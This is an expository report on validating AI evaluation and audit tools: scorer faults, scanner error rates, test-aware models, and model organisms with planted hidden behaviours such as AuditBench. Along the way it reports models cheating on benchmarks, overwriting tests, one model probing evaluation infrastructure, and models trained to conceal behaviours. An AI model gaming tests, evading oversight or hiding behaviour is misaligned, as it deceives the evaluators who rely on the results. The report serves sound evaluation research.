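# Validating AI evaluation and audit tools when the tested model is stochastic, updated or aware of testing

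## Evaluation tools, their errors, and three complications

An AI evaluation gives a model tasks and turns what the model does into a result, such as a score or a finding that it broke a rule. Developers, customers and government institutes use these results to compare models and decide how far to trust them. Software does most of the marking, and it can pass a model that should have failed, miss a violation, or report one that never happened. In this report, a "tool" is any part of an evaluation or audit that produces a verdict. Validating a tool means measuring how often it makes such mistakes by running it on cases where the correct verdict is already known.

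### From task to verdict

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, describe one ordinary evaluation from start to finish. They tested how well language models handle cybersecurity work using Cybench, a benchmark of 40 professional-level puzzles from four hacking competitions. In each puzzle, the model has to find a secret string in a computer system. The researchers ran each puzzle ten times, for a total of 400 runs, and gave the model a sealed-off Linux machine and up to 2.5 million tokens per run. They told the model that it was solving security tasks but did not explicitly say that this was an evaluation.

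The harness is the software that sets up the tasks, runs the model on them and records what happens. The record of one run is called a transcript. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), a harness assembles the prompt, works out whether the model's output is an answer, a request to use a tool or unusable, carries out the tool calls, handles errors, shortens the history when it grows too long, and decides when to stop. A fault in the harness can corrupt every verdict that depends on it. *Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (2026) describes a 3,700-line harness for machine-learning research tasks in which a mismatch between the Python and Go parts recorded every script failure as a success, without any error message.

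The scorer then decides by a fixed rule whether the model solved the task. On Cybench, for example, the model passes if it submits the right string. A fixed rule can fail a model that should pass or pass one that should fail. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, found tasks in CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce results from published papers, where the expected answer was "blue" and the scorer rejected "light blue". Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old transcripts and found that some models had looked up Cybench solutions on the internet. On another benchmark, where the task was to exploit a particular software vulnerability, models had crashed the server with a crude denial-of-service attack, and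 the scorer had passed them. The scorer applied its rule correctly in these cases, but a reader would wrongly take the passes to mean that the models had solved the tasks as intended.

Many tasks have no answer that a fixed rule can check, so evaluators use a judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Dubois and colleagues list known biases of judges, including a preference for longer answers and for outputs from the judge's own model or similar ones.

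A scanner searches finished transcripts for a stated kind of behaviour. The Cybench scores were lower than the researchers expected, and when they read some transcripts they found the model declining steps as "too dangerous". Their first scanner looked for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" but missed refusals phrased in other ways, so they replaced it with one built on a language model. If a scanner misses a refusal, the final score counts unwillingness as inability. Scanners can also raise false alarms. Those that Mohl and colleagues built reported missing Python packages in CORE-Bench as broken equipment, when installing the packages was part of the task.

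Cybench did not use the remaining kind of tool, the investigator agent, which is a language-model agent that questions and probes a tested model to find hidden behaviour. An investigator agent can err by flagging a harmless model or by clearing one that has hidden behaviour.

### Counting the errors

A reference case is an input, a transcript or a whole model whose correct verdict the evaluator knows independently of the tool. Sometimes a simple program can establish the correct verdict, but more often people label transcripts or researchers plant a behaviour in a model. Such cases can be scarce. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests frontier models, had already begun using language-model monitors on its evaluations when it built MALT, a labelled dataset to check them. MALT contains manually reviewed transcripts of behaviour that threatens an evaluation, such as gaming the scoring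 or deliberately underperforming. It also contains a large collection of confirmed benign runs, which are needed to count false alarms.

The human labels used to check a tool can themselves be wrong. Mohl and colleagues warn that their graders may have missed violations in long transcripts. The graders also saw the scanners' output while labelling the test set, which could have biased the labels towards the scanners' results. Dubois and colleagues advise hiding such output from graders.

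A tool's sensitivity is the share of cases with the property sought that it flags. Its specificity is the share of cases without the property that it leaves unflagged. Prevalence is the share of all the cases examined that actually have the property.

Take a scanner that looks for rule-breaking in agent transcripts, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. An evaluator runs it on 1,000 transcripts, and in 20 of them (2%) the agent really did break a rule. On average the results look like this, in a layout that statisticians call a confusion matrix:

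| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule broken | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No rule broken | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 flags are right, about 25%. This share is the positive predictive value, the probability that a flagged case is a true one:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

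The figure is low because honest transcripts outnumber the others 49 to 1, so the 5% of honest transcripts that are wrongly flagged outnumber the 80% of the others that are correctly flagged. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged transcripts that are clean, is 931 out of 935, or 99.6%. This is only slightly better than the 98% that a scanner would score if it never flagged anything.

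The same scanner's flags would be right 80% of the time at a prevalence of 20%, but less than 2% of the time at 0.1%. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* gives the example of a medical test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. A positive result is right 82% of the time when half the population has the condition, but 19% of the time when 5% has it. People who judge a detector by its error rates and ignore how rare its target is commit the base-rate fallacy.

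A prevalence of 2% is the right order of magnitude for a behaviour of this kind. Hamin and Edelman estimate that models succeeded by cheating in between 0.1% and 4.8% of transcripts, depending on the benchmark and the kind of cheating. These figures are lower bounds and exclude failed attempts, so rule-breaking, successful or not, is probably more common.

A sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 are, if anything, generous figures for a scanner. Mohl and colleagues tested two language models as scanners for four kinds of benchmark flaw, and none of the eight combinations reached both figures. For transcripts in which the agent had improper access to the answer, one model had a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.84, and the other had 0.42 and 0.95. For broken equipment, the weaker scanner flagged 17% of the transcripts with the fault and 8% of those without it, which is barely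 better than guessing. Scanners do much better on easier targets. The final refusal scanner in the Cybench study, for example, agreed with a researcher's labels 99% of the time.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can foresee an agent's unethical action. Its standard for a useful monitor, at a prevalence of 8%, is to miss at most 25% of true cases and be right in at least 70% of its flags. No model tested met both conditions. The scanner in the running example would also fall short of this standard, since only 58% of its flags would be right at that prevalence.

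The scanner is still useful. CAISI points out that spot checks may not catch infrequent behaviour. If 2% of transcripts contain violations, someone who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing none. Someone who instead reads the 65 transcripts the scanner flags finds 16 of the 20 violations. But the share of transcripts flagged is a misleading measure of the violation rate, because the scanner flags 6.5% of them, more than three times the true rate.

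In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a real tool of this kind, a language-model monitor that it used to detect out-of-scope or forbidden actions in its cyber evaluations. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, and estimated how often it missed cheating by using examples that people had found by hand. AISI presents the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cheating. They are lower bounds only if false alarms are rare. The scanner in the running example misses a fifth of the violations but still reports far too many because of its false alarms.

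### Why a good benchmark does not validate the tool

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, distinguish the benchmark, which is the "what" of an evaluation (tasks, data, correct answers, scoring criteria), from the harness, which is the "how". Either can be sound while the other is broken. For example, an expert could read all 40 Cybench puzzles and find them excellent without learning whether the harness records failures as successes. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes evaluation as a chain in which a weakness at one link can invalidate the conclusions drawn further down.

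Harness faults are also hard to notice. Ordinary software tests usually pass or fail, but an evaluation produces a continuous score, and Zhao and colleagues note that a fault may show up only as a small shift in that score. Of the 57 harnesses they studied, 22.8% quantify the uncertainty of their scores and 8.8% alert the user when a score degrades between runs. Even a harness with no bugs affects the result. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites independent monitoring in which changing the scaffold (the code that manages the model's tools and context) moved GPT-5's score on a coding benchmark by up to 11 percentage points. By comparison, papers routinely report gains of 2 to 4 points as progress.

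Evaluators can also wrongly suspect the tool. When scores stuck at 90.5% of the best known result, the developers of the Python and Go harness suspected their own code, but the cause was a component that the tested model kept choosing. Without a separate check of the tool, an evaluator has no good way to tell a fault in the tool from an effect of the model's behavior.

### Three complications

Sensitivity and specificity are convenient because an evaluator can measure them once and apply them to new data. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* states that this requires the same reference standard and similar settings and populations. For a scanner, the population is the set of transcripts that the tested model produces, which may differ from what the evaluator expects for three reasons.

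A stochastic model can behave differently each time it is given the same task, so a single evaluation result is only one sample of its behavior. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on real business software, one agent attempted the same task three times from an identical starting state, and its scores ranged from 0.000 to 0.679. Scores vary less over a whole benchmark, but they still vary. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on a coding benchmark and found that a model's single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Scores varied even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model always choose the most likely next word.

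Even a scanner that reads a transcript perfectly can leave open how often the model breaks rules. More runs reduce that uncertainty, but they don't correct a scanner's errors. For example, if the model breaks a rule in 2% of runs, a scanner with false positives may have a flag rate that settles at 6.5% over thousands of runs.

When a model is updated, the tool's error rates were measured on the previous version, and the new one may break rules in ways that the violation scanner was never checked against. The keyword scanner for refusals failed partly because different generations of models refused in different words. Suppose that an update lowers the violation scanner's sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.50. In 1,000 transcripts it would then flag about 59 cases instead of 65. That difference is well within ordinary chance, so an evaluator could not detect the drop from the output. The model's name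 may also stay the same after an update. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of governments, warns that providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

When a model is aware of testing, a tool may accurately measure behaviour that occurs only in tests. For example, if the model breaks rules in 2% of test runs and 6% of its ordinary work, a flawless scanner of the test runs will report 2%. Even a small detail can reveal the test. Dubois and colleagues mention that error messages in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, showed the model a file path containing the word "benchmark", which researchers discovered only later.

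### Misread behaviour and unrepresentative behaviour

The last complication is a different kind of problem from a scanner's ordinary mistakes, which are missing a violation in the transcript or reporting one that isn't there. When a test elicits unrepresentative behaviour, the tool reports the transcript correctly, but the model would have acted differently outside the test. This is a problem of what the governments' guide calls external validity, which is whether results obtained under test conditions hold in real-world conditions.

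In one AISI evaluation, someone had misconfigured a task so that nobody could solve it. The tested model kept trying to cheat. It even ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and it set off a security alert. The transcript shows clearly what the model did, but it cannot show how often a model in ordinary use would meet an impossible task or whether it would react in the same way.

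Reference cases readily expose misreading, because a careful reader can label a transcript correctly from its contents. Detecting unrepresentative behaviour requires knowing what the model does outside the test. Even if experts replaced the scanner and labelled all 1,000 transcripts without error, an evaluator would still not know whether the 2% holds elsewhere. To find out, the evaluator has to compare conditions, for instance runs with and without the cues that give a test away. Researchers can build a reference case for this problem by training a model to behave well only when it sees signs of a test, but this shows only whether an evaluation detects that particular planted difference. The governments' guide also cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

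## Checking the harness and scorer with known answers

An evaluator should check the harness and scorer before the other tools, because judges and scanners work on the runs that the harness records. The basic method is to run known-answer controls, which are cases whose correct verdict the evaluator already knows. If "solved" is the positive verdict, solutions that should pass measure the scorer's sensitivity, and solutions that should fail measure its specificity.

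Few benchmark developers publish the results of such controls. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. In seven of the ten, the scorer could record the wrong result for a task. In seven, an agent could pass a task without the skill being tested, or fail it despite having the skill. Six had reference solutions that a program could run, and only one reported the score of a trivial agent. Developers may have fixed some of these problems since then.

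### Five checks

The easiest check is to run an agent that ends its run without doing anything. The scorer should fail it on every task. On τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer and updates a database of flight bookings or shop orders. Zhu and colleagues found that a do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. In the tasks it passed, the customer wants something against the rules, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, so the right outcome is an unchanged database. An agent built on GPT-4o passed only 35% of the airline tasks. The fault inflates scores, but a competent agent gains less than 38 points from it, because it would have passed many of those tasks by handling them correctly.

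WebArena, which tests agents on websites, had a similar fault. Its language-model judge accepted an empty reply where the correct answer was "N/A". WebArena also searched replies for the right text and ignored the rest. These faults raised scores by between 1.4% and 5.2%.

A do-nothing agent can reveal a scorer that passes everything, but not one that wrongly passes only agents that do something. Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that copied the whole τ-bench database into its reply. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because some tasks only require particular text to appear somewhere in the answer. A do-nothing agent also can't reveal a scorer that is too strict, because the agent should fail anyway.

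The reference solution, usually written by the task's author, must pass. If it fails, the expected answer may be wrong, a software package may be missing, or the environment may have changed. OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer programs, looked for particular elements on live web pages. By the time of the audit, changes to those websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section. Zhu and colleagues put the resulting drop in score at 28 percentage points for the best open-source agent of the time, which is the largest drop that 13 broken tasks out of 46 can cause. OSWorld had no program that solved its tasks automatically. Running one regularly would have revealed the broken tasks soon after each website changed.

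Impossible tasks can also distort results other than the score. In the running example, 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain a violation. Suppose the transcripts come from ten runs of each of 100 tasks, two of which are impossible. If the model breaks a rule whenever it gets stuck, as the model in AISI's misconfigured task did, those two tasks could account for all 20 violations. An evaluator who had first run the reference solutions would have known to set those transcripts aside.

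A passing reference solution does not show that anyone else could pass. The same person often writes the solution and the scorer and builds the same unstated assumptions into both. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a task in ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis, where the instructions named one data file and the reference solution read another, so a model that followed the instructions would work from the wrong data.

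Next, the evaluator puts a mistake into a correct solution and checks that the scorer rejects it. If the altered solution passes, the tests are too thin. KernelBench has models write small programs for graphics processors, and its scorer compares their output with that of a correct program on random inputs. The inputs varied in their values but never in their shape or memory layout, and in some tasks the values didn't affect the correct output. For example, one task takes the average of a softmax, a function whose outputs always add up to one, so the answer is the same for every input of a given size. A program that ignored its input and returned that constant would pass. Zhu and colleagues had a language model write extra tests, verified them by hand, and ran them on existing KernelBench solutions. They concluded that the original scorer had overstated the share of correct programs by 31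 percentage points.

The broken solutions should include one that attacks the scorer. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite the files inside without the password. It could replace each test with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

This check covers only the errors the evaluator thinks to introduce. One problem in SWE-bench, where models fix real bugs in open-source software, involves missing values in two columns of data. The test removes values from the same rows in both columns, so a submitted fix passed even though it stops with an error when the columns have different numbers of missing values.

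The scorer must also pass a correct but unusual solution. If it rejects one, it is too strict and will lower scores. BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, compares the result of a model's query with that of a single reference query. One of its questions asks for details of the country with the smallest population. If two countries tie, one reasonable query returns both and another returns only one, and BIRD would reject whichever differs from its reference. The evaluator can only try alternatives that someone has thought of, and capable models may find others.

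Finally, the evaluator scores the same saved output twice and compares the verdicts. If they differ, the scorer depends on something other than the output, such as a time limit on a slow machine, the random choices of a language-model judge, or data left over from earlier scoring. The evaluator uses a saved output because a new run would mix the scorer's variation with the tested model's. Matching verdicts can still both be wrong, for example when a scorer passes every output.

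A benchmark can do well on checks like these and still produce misleading passes. Cybench met every checklist item that concerned its tasks and scoring, yet some models had looked up its solutions on the internet, which was visible only in the transcripts.

### Planting defects in the scorer

The checks themselves may miss faults. Software engineers measure this by fault injection, which means putting a known defect into a copy of a program and seeing whether their tests detect it. Evaluators can do the same by running their checks on scorers known to be defective and scorers known to be sound. The checks' sensitivity is the share of defective scorers they flag, and their specificity is the share of sound scorers they pass.

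Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, applied this method to the scorer of τ-bench. That scorer passes a run if the final database matches the one that the reference solution would have produced and the agent's replies contain any required text. To work out the correct database, the scorer carries out the reference solution on the same database that it is grading, so it can leave changes behind. Chen therefore wrote five rules about the state of the database, called state-integrity invariants, which should hold for every task:

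- Scoring a run leaves the database unchanged.
- Scoring a run twice gives the same verdict and leaves the same database.
- The verdict does not depend on the order in which the harness scores the runs.
- If the scorer crashes partway, it restores the database and reports the error.
- After a run ends, the database still holds what the agent left there, and the record of the run gains no further actions.

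Chen added known-answer controls. A run that achieves nothing must fail, as must one in which the agent says the right words without making the required changes. The reference solution must pass, and so must an answer that uses an accepted alternative spelling. The controls and the five invariants find different faults. A scorer that gives wrong verdicts satisfies all the invariants if it leaves the database unchanged, and one that corrupts the database satisfies the controls if its verdicts happen to be right.

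Chen then planted 21 variants of defect, drawn from seven classes, in each of three targets: τ-bench's retail tasks, its airline tasks, and an artificial set of tasks written for the study. In six of the 63 combinations, Chen could not show that the altered scorer behaved differently from the sound one, so the main count uses the other 57.

| Planted defect | Combinations caught | Check that no other could replace |
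|---|---|---|
| Changes the database and never restores it | 9 of 9 | A run that achieves nothing must fail |
| Restores the database only if scoring succeeds | 9 of 9 | A crash must restore the database |
| Restores the database but not the record of actions | 9 of 9 | None |
| Gives verdicts that depend on scoring order | 9 of 9 | Order must not matter |
| Passes every run | 6 of 9 | A run that achieves nothing must fail |
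| Ignores the database | 7 of 7 | A run that achieves nothing must fail |
| Accepts only the exact wording | 5 of 5 | An alternative spelling must pass |

The checks caught 54 of the 57 combinations, or 95%. Over all 63, they raised an alarm in 56, or 89%. Chen notes that they caught at least one variant of every class but warns that this summary hides the misses. The three misses were the same variant in each target, a scorer that suppresses its own errors. The crash check works only when an error is visible, so it recorded "not applicable" where it should have raised an alarm. An evaluator should find out why such a check did not apply before counting it as passed.

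The checks raised no false alarm on the sound scorer in any of the three targets. This is weak evidence of specificity because it comes from a single artificial scoring program written for the study. Chen built both the checks and the defects, and describes the catch rate as a property of this set of defects rather than a detection rate for unknown ones.

The method also did not work on AppWorld, a separately developed benchmark. Testing whether a correct solution passes requires an outside program to reconstruct the state that the solution leaves behind, and AppWorld's records do not contain enough information to do so. Chen therefore reports no catch rate for AppWorld.

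### A scorer that read the reference solution

The study grew out of a real defect that Chen had found in earlier work on τ-bench. The scoring function records the state of the agent's database, resets the database, and runs the reference solution to find the correct final state. It then compares the two states and returns a correct verdict, but it never restores the agent's database, which is left in the state the reference solution produced.

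τ-bench's own software is unaffected, because it uses the verdict straight away and does not look at the database again. Chen's harness scored each run a second time after the session had ended. By then it was comparing the reference solution with itself, so almost everything passed. Chen attributes the unsafe side effect to τ-bench and the second reading to the study's own harness, and does not claim that scores from τ-bench's own software are too high.

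The error affected an evaluation of 4,320 runs by four agents on 30 retail tasks. Chen could not repeat the runs, because the model provider offers neither fixed random seeds nor frozen model versions, so he replayed every recorded tool call on a clean database. The replay reproduced all 33,402 recorded tool outputs exactly. The error could not affect the 137 runs that had ended at the step limit, and the replay gave the original verdict for all of them. Under the corrected scoring, the number of runs with the right final database fell from 4,194 to 2,883. The overall success rate, which also depends on the required text, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. 1,244 runs changed from pass to fail, and none changed the other way.

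The correction also changed the agents' ranking, because it lowered their scores by different amounts, from 24 to 34 percentage points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash originally scored highest, at 98.0%, although its lead over Qwen3.7-Plus was too small to be meaningful. An evaluator who assumed that the faulty scorer inflated every score equally would have wrongly chosen DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. After the correction, it came third, almost nine points behind Qwen3.7-Plus, which led with 73.1%. Qwen3.7-Plus's lead over Qwen3.8-Max was also too small to be meaningful.

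A do-nothing agent would have exposed this fault. Chen constructed a run in which the agent changes nothing and says goodbye, and the faulty harness counted its database as correct. The same agent would have correctly failed in τ-bench's own software, because the error came only from how Chen's harness used the scorer. Known-answer controls therefore have to run through the complete harness, with the steps in the same order as in a real run. For any harness that grades agents, Chen also recommends scoring a finished run twice and confirming that the database still holds what the agent left. Neither check needs a language model or a person, so developers can run both whenever the code changes.

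Results can depend on the harness even when the scorer is correct. With the scoring repaired, Chen translated the agents' tool descriptions into Chinese and left the rest of their instructions in English. The share of runs that stalled, meaning the agent gave at least five almost empty replies in a row, fell from 9.8% to 0.65%, and the success rate rose by 9.6 percentage points. The two sets of runs came from different periods, so an unannounced change by the provider could explain part of the difference. A known-answer control would not flag an effect of the translation, because neither version of the harness is wrong. Evaluators also cannot assume that such an effect holds elsewhere. When the simulated customer wrote in Chinese instead of English, one agent stalled about twice as often on the retail tasks but less than half as often on the airline tasks.

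### Automated audits of benchmarks

Running solutions through a harness cannot reveal every contradiction between a task's instructions and its scorer, so checking also requires reading both. Tu and colleagues built BenchGuard, which has a language model look for inconsistencies among a task's instructions, reference solution, scorer and environment settings. They used it to find 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's creators later confirmed, even though the creators and nine subject experts had already reviewed the tasks. In one task, the instructions asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, while the scorer searched for the drugs' ordinary names.

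Those 12 defects cannot be used to measure how much BenchGuard misses, because the audit itself produced the list. BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, has a better reference. Experts had independently re-reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17, and Tu and colleagues divided these revisions into 24 issues. In 21 of them, the instructions left out something that a solver needed to know.

The best single model exactly matched 13 of the 24 issues (54%). The combined findings of five models exactly matched 20 (83.3%), or 23 if partial matches count. The five-model audit cost less than $15, but it produced 383 findings for 50 tasks, many of them duplicates, which someone then has to sort. A language model judged whether a finding and an expert's issue described the same problem. Tu and colleagues checked the 20 exact matches by hand and found no mistakes, but with two other models as judges,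 the number of exact matches was 19 and 17.

The 83.3% is a sensitivity, measured against what the experts found. An evaluator would also want BenchGuard's precision (positive predictive value). Depending on the model, between 23% and 47% of the findings on the revised tasks exactly matched an expert's issue. Tu and colleagues call such a figure a "human alignment rate, not true precision", because the experts' list is incomplete. In one task, the reference solution drops two samples that the instructions never mention. All five models reported this but the experts had not, so five apparently sound findings count as unmatched. The experts also made at least one revision that was probably unnecessary, telling solvers to give an answer as a decimal and not a percentage, although the judge accepted both.

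Tu and colleagues sorted all 272 unmatched findings. They classed 24 as strong signs of a real inconsistency, and these came down to five distinct problems. The other 248 were mostly complaints with no demonstrated effect on scores, objections to defensible scientific choices, or requests for information that the harness already supplied. So most of the unmatched findings were probably of little use, but the researchers did the sorting themselves and describe the five problems as possible and unconfirmed. Evaluators also cannot measure BenchGuard's specificity, because nobody has established which of the 50 tasks are free of defects.

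### Errors that survived expert screening

SWE-bench Verified is a version of SWE-bench made to exclude faulty problems. In 2024, three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of the 500, in which at least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

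That figure applies only to the 138 problems, which OpenAI chose because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Problems whose tests reject correct solutions are especially likely to be in such a group. The table gives the counts for this audit and a later one of SWE-bench Pro. The numbers of flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified are calculated from the percentages.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (public part) |
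|---|---|---|
| Problems in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| Problems selected for close review | 138 | 286 |
| Problems found flawed | about 82 | 200 by agents and a researcher; 249 by engineers |
| Share of the selected problems | 59.4% | 69.9%; 87.1% |
| Share of the whole benchmark | 16.4% | 27.4%; 34.1% |

If the engineers were right, at least 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified is flawed. The true share is probably higher, because the audit didn't cover the other 362 problems. But it could reach 59.4% only if those problems were flawed as often as the ones o3 kept failing.

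Most of the flaws lower scores. In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution does not need. One set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails immediately. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. One description covers a single bug, but its tests cover three. The reference solution passes in both examples because the tests came from the same code change as the solution. A correct solution written by someone who had seen only the description would have failed, revealing the fault.

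Overly strict tests can also reward a model for having seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. When a strong model passes such a problem, the result may be better evidence of what was in its training data than of how well it programs.

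The selection also makes the audit less useful for finding tests that are too lenient, since models tend to pass those problems. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which the tests for about 5% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified accepted an incorrect fix. The benchmark therefore contains errors in both directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out for any particular model.

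In February 2026, OpenAI advised developers to use SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that advice in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Language-model agents examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 of them broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinions before seeing the automated analysis, and their reviews found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks are broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the audit does not show how many broken tasks the filter missed.

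The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents chose it in 4.1%. An evaluator who relied on the agents alone would have missed many of the faults that raise scores.

Unusual results can show an evaluator where to look first. Zhu and colleagues point out that an easy task that agents consistently fail may be impossible, and that success only on the difficult tasks may indicate a shortcut. OpenAI's choice of problems that o3 kept failing fits the first pattern. To find lenient tests, an evaluator also has to examine passes, starting with those by a weak or idle agent on tasks it should not have been able to solve.

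## Measuring missed findings with models that have planted behaviours

An evaluator can test a scorer by writing a broken solution, but testing a scanner or an investigator agent requires a model that misbehaves, and natural examples are scarce. In the running example, the agent breaks a rule in 2% of transcripts, so a person would have to read about 5,000 transcripts to collect 100 violations. A model trained to break rules in half of its runs would produce about 100 violations in 200 transcripts. If the scanner flagged 80 of 100 violations, the evaluator would estimate its sensitivity at 0.80, give or take about eight percentage points.

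Researchers call a model with a planted behaviour a model organism. For a scanner, each of the organism's transcripts can serve as a reference case once someone has confirmed that it contains a violation. For an investigator agent, the reference case is the whole model, and because the researchers know which behaviour they planted, they can count an audit as a miss if the agent doesn't name it.

### Checking the organism

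Training does not always produce the intended model, and errors in the organism can then look like errors by the agent. The researchers therefore have to check the organism before using it.

Researchers first need to confirm that the planted behaviour appears when it should. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) measures how often a model shows its planted behaviour on prompts that contain the trigger and on matching prompts that don't. For example, Wang and colleagues trained medical models to choose a low dose when the patient is Asian. A model that chooses a low dose for everyone would score well on the trigger prompts without having learned the bias.

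The untrained base model should also lack the behaviour. If it already flatters its users, an agent that reports flattery has not found anything the researchers planted. A stricter comparison uses a control model with similar training but without the behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, built five pairs of organisms and controls. Each organism misbehaved, for instance by leaving out warnings about obvious dangers, only when its instructions suggested that nobody would review its answers. They tried ten prompting attacks, such as supplying the first words of the model's answer, and the organisms and controls showed the bad behaviour at indistinguishable rates. Without the controls, an attack that produced bad behaviour in an organism would have looked like a successful detection.

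Training a model to show a planted behaviour must leave its general abilities intact. Wang and colleagues compare two models that both show the same planted behaviour about 71% of the time. One answers ordinary questions normally, but the other repeats itself. Another model, trained to answer only "yes" or "no" about buying a car, gives no reason when asked for one. An investigator agent may fail on such a model because the model can no longer hold a conversation.

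Finally, the training should not add other behaviours, because an agent that reports one of them gets no credit for a correct finding. In *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, agents compared an organism with its base model and found real differences, but not the intended secret behaviour. The post attributes this to the organism, but an evaluator who looked only at the success rate would have thought the agents were at fault.

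### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of investigator agents on such models in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available model, which they trained to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user or promoting itself, show up in most conversations. Others appear only in particular contexts. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

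The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, the model learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it learned from 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which PRISM-4 had behaved that way.

Many of the models then confessed when asked. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' March 2026 blog post, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on conversations on about 9%. The researchers therefore trained the models not to confess, using two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used edited conversations in which a harmless answer replaced the confession. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also used the original confessions, as examples of what to avoid. After KTO, the rates fell to about 2% and 1% respectively. Fourteen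 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confessions give 56 models.

To check that the behaviours were present, the researchers tested each model on 50 scenarios designed to elicit its behaviour, and a judge scored the answers from 1 to 10. All 56 models scored higher than the base Llama model. This is a fairly lenient test, since a model can score higher on average and still show its behaviour only weakly. Kane and colleagues set a stricter criterion in advance for the smaller AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B. A model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the base model. They then tested seven models.

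To check for unintended behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model search 11,060 audit transcripts for anything they had not planted. In 20.3% of them, the tested model had continued past the end of its answer and written the user's next message. Almost all of these transcripts came from models trained with KTO. On average, 11.2% of the KTO training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of responses flagged for this fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and on inspection the remaining flags were false alarms.

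The fault could have made audits easier, because one auditing technique gets the model to write the user's side of the conversation. The fault seems to have had little effect on the average, however. An agent that could only chat with the model had a success rate of about 37% in the March post, which predates the correction, and the corrected figure is 35.5%. Anyone comparing new results with published ones should still check which version of the models each study used.

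Sheshadri and colleagues also examined three of the retrained models more closely. On average, these kept 95.4% of the base model's performance on four instruction-following tests. They sometimes invented facts, such as the number of parameters in PRISM-4, and wandered off topic. The researchers consider these behaviours normal for such narrow training, but an agent that reported them would get no credit.

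### How the audits went

The investigator agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It chats with the tested model, keeps notes and writes up suspected behaviours. After 25,000 tokens, it must cut its list to ten guesses or fewer. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the guesses with a description of the planted behaviour and counts the audit as a success if any guess captures that behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model in each of 13 settings, or 896 audits per setting. In one setting the agent could only chat, and each of the others added one technique.

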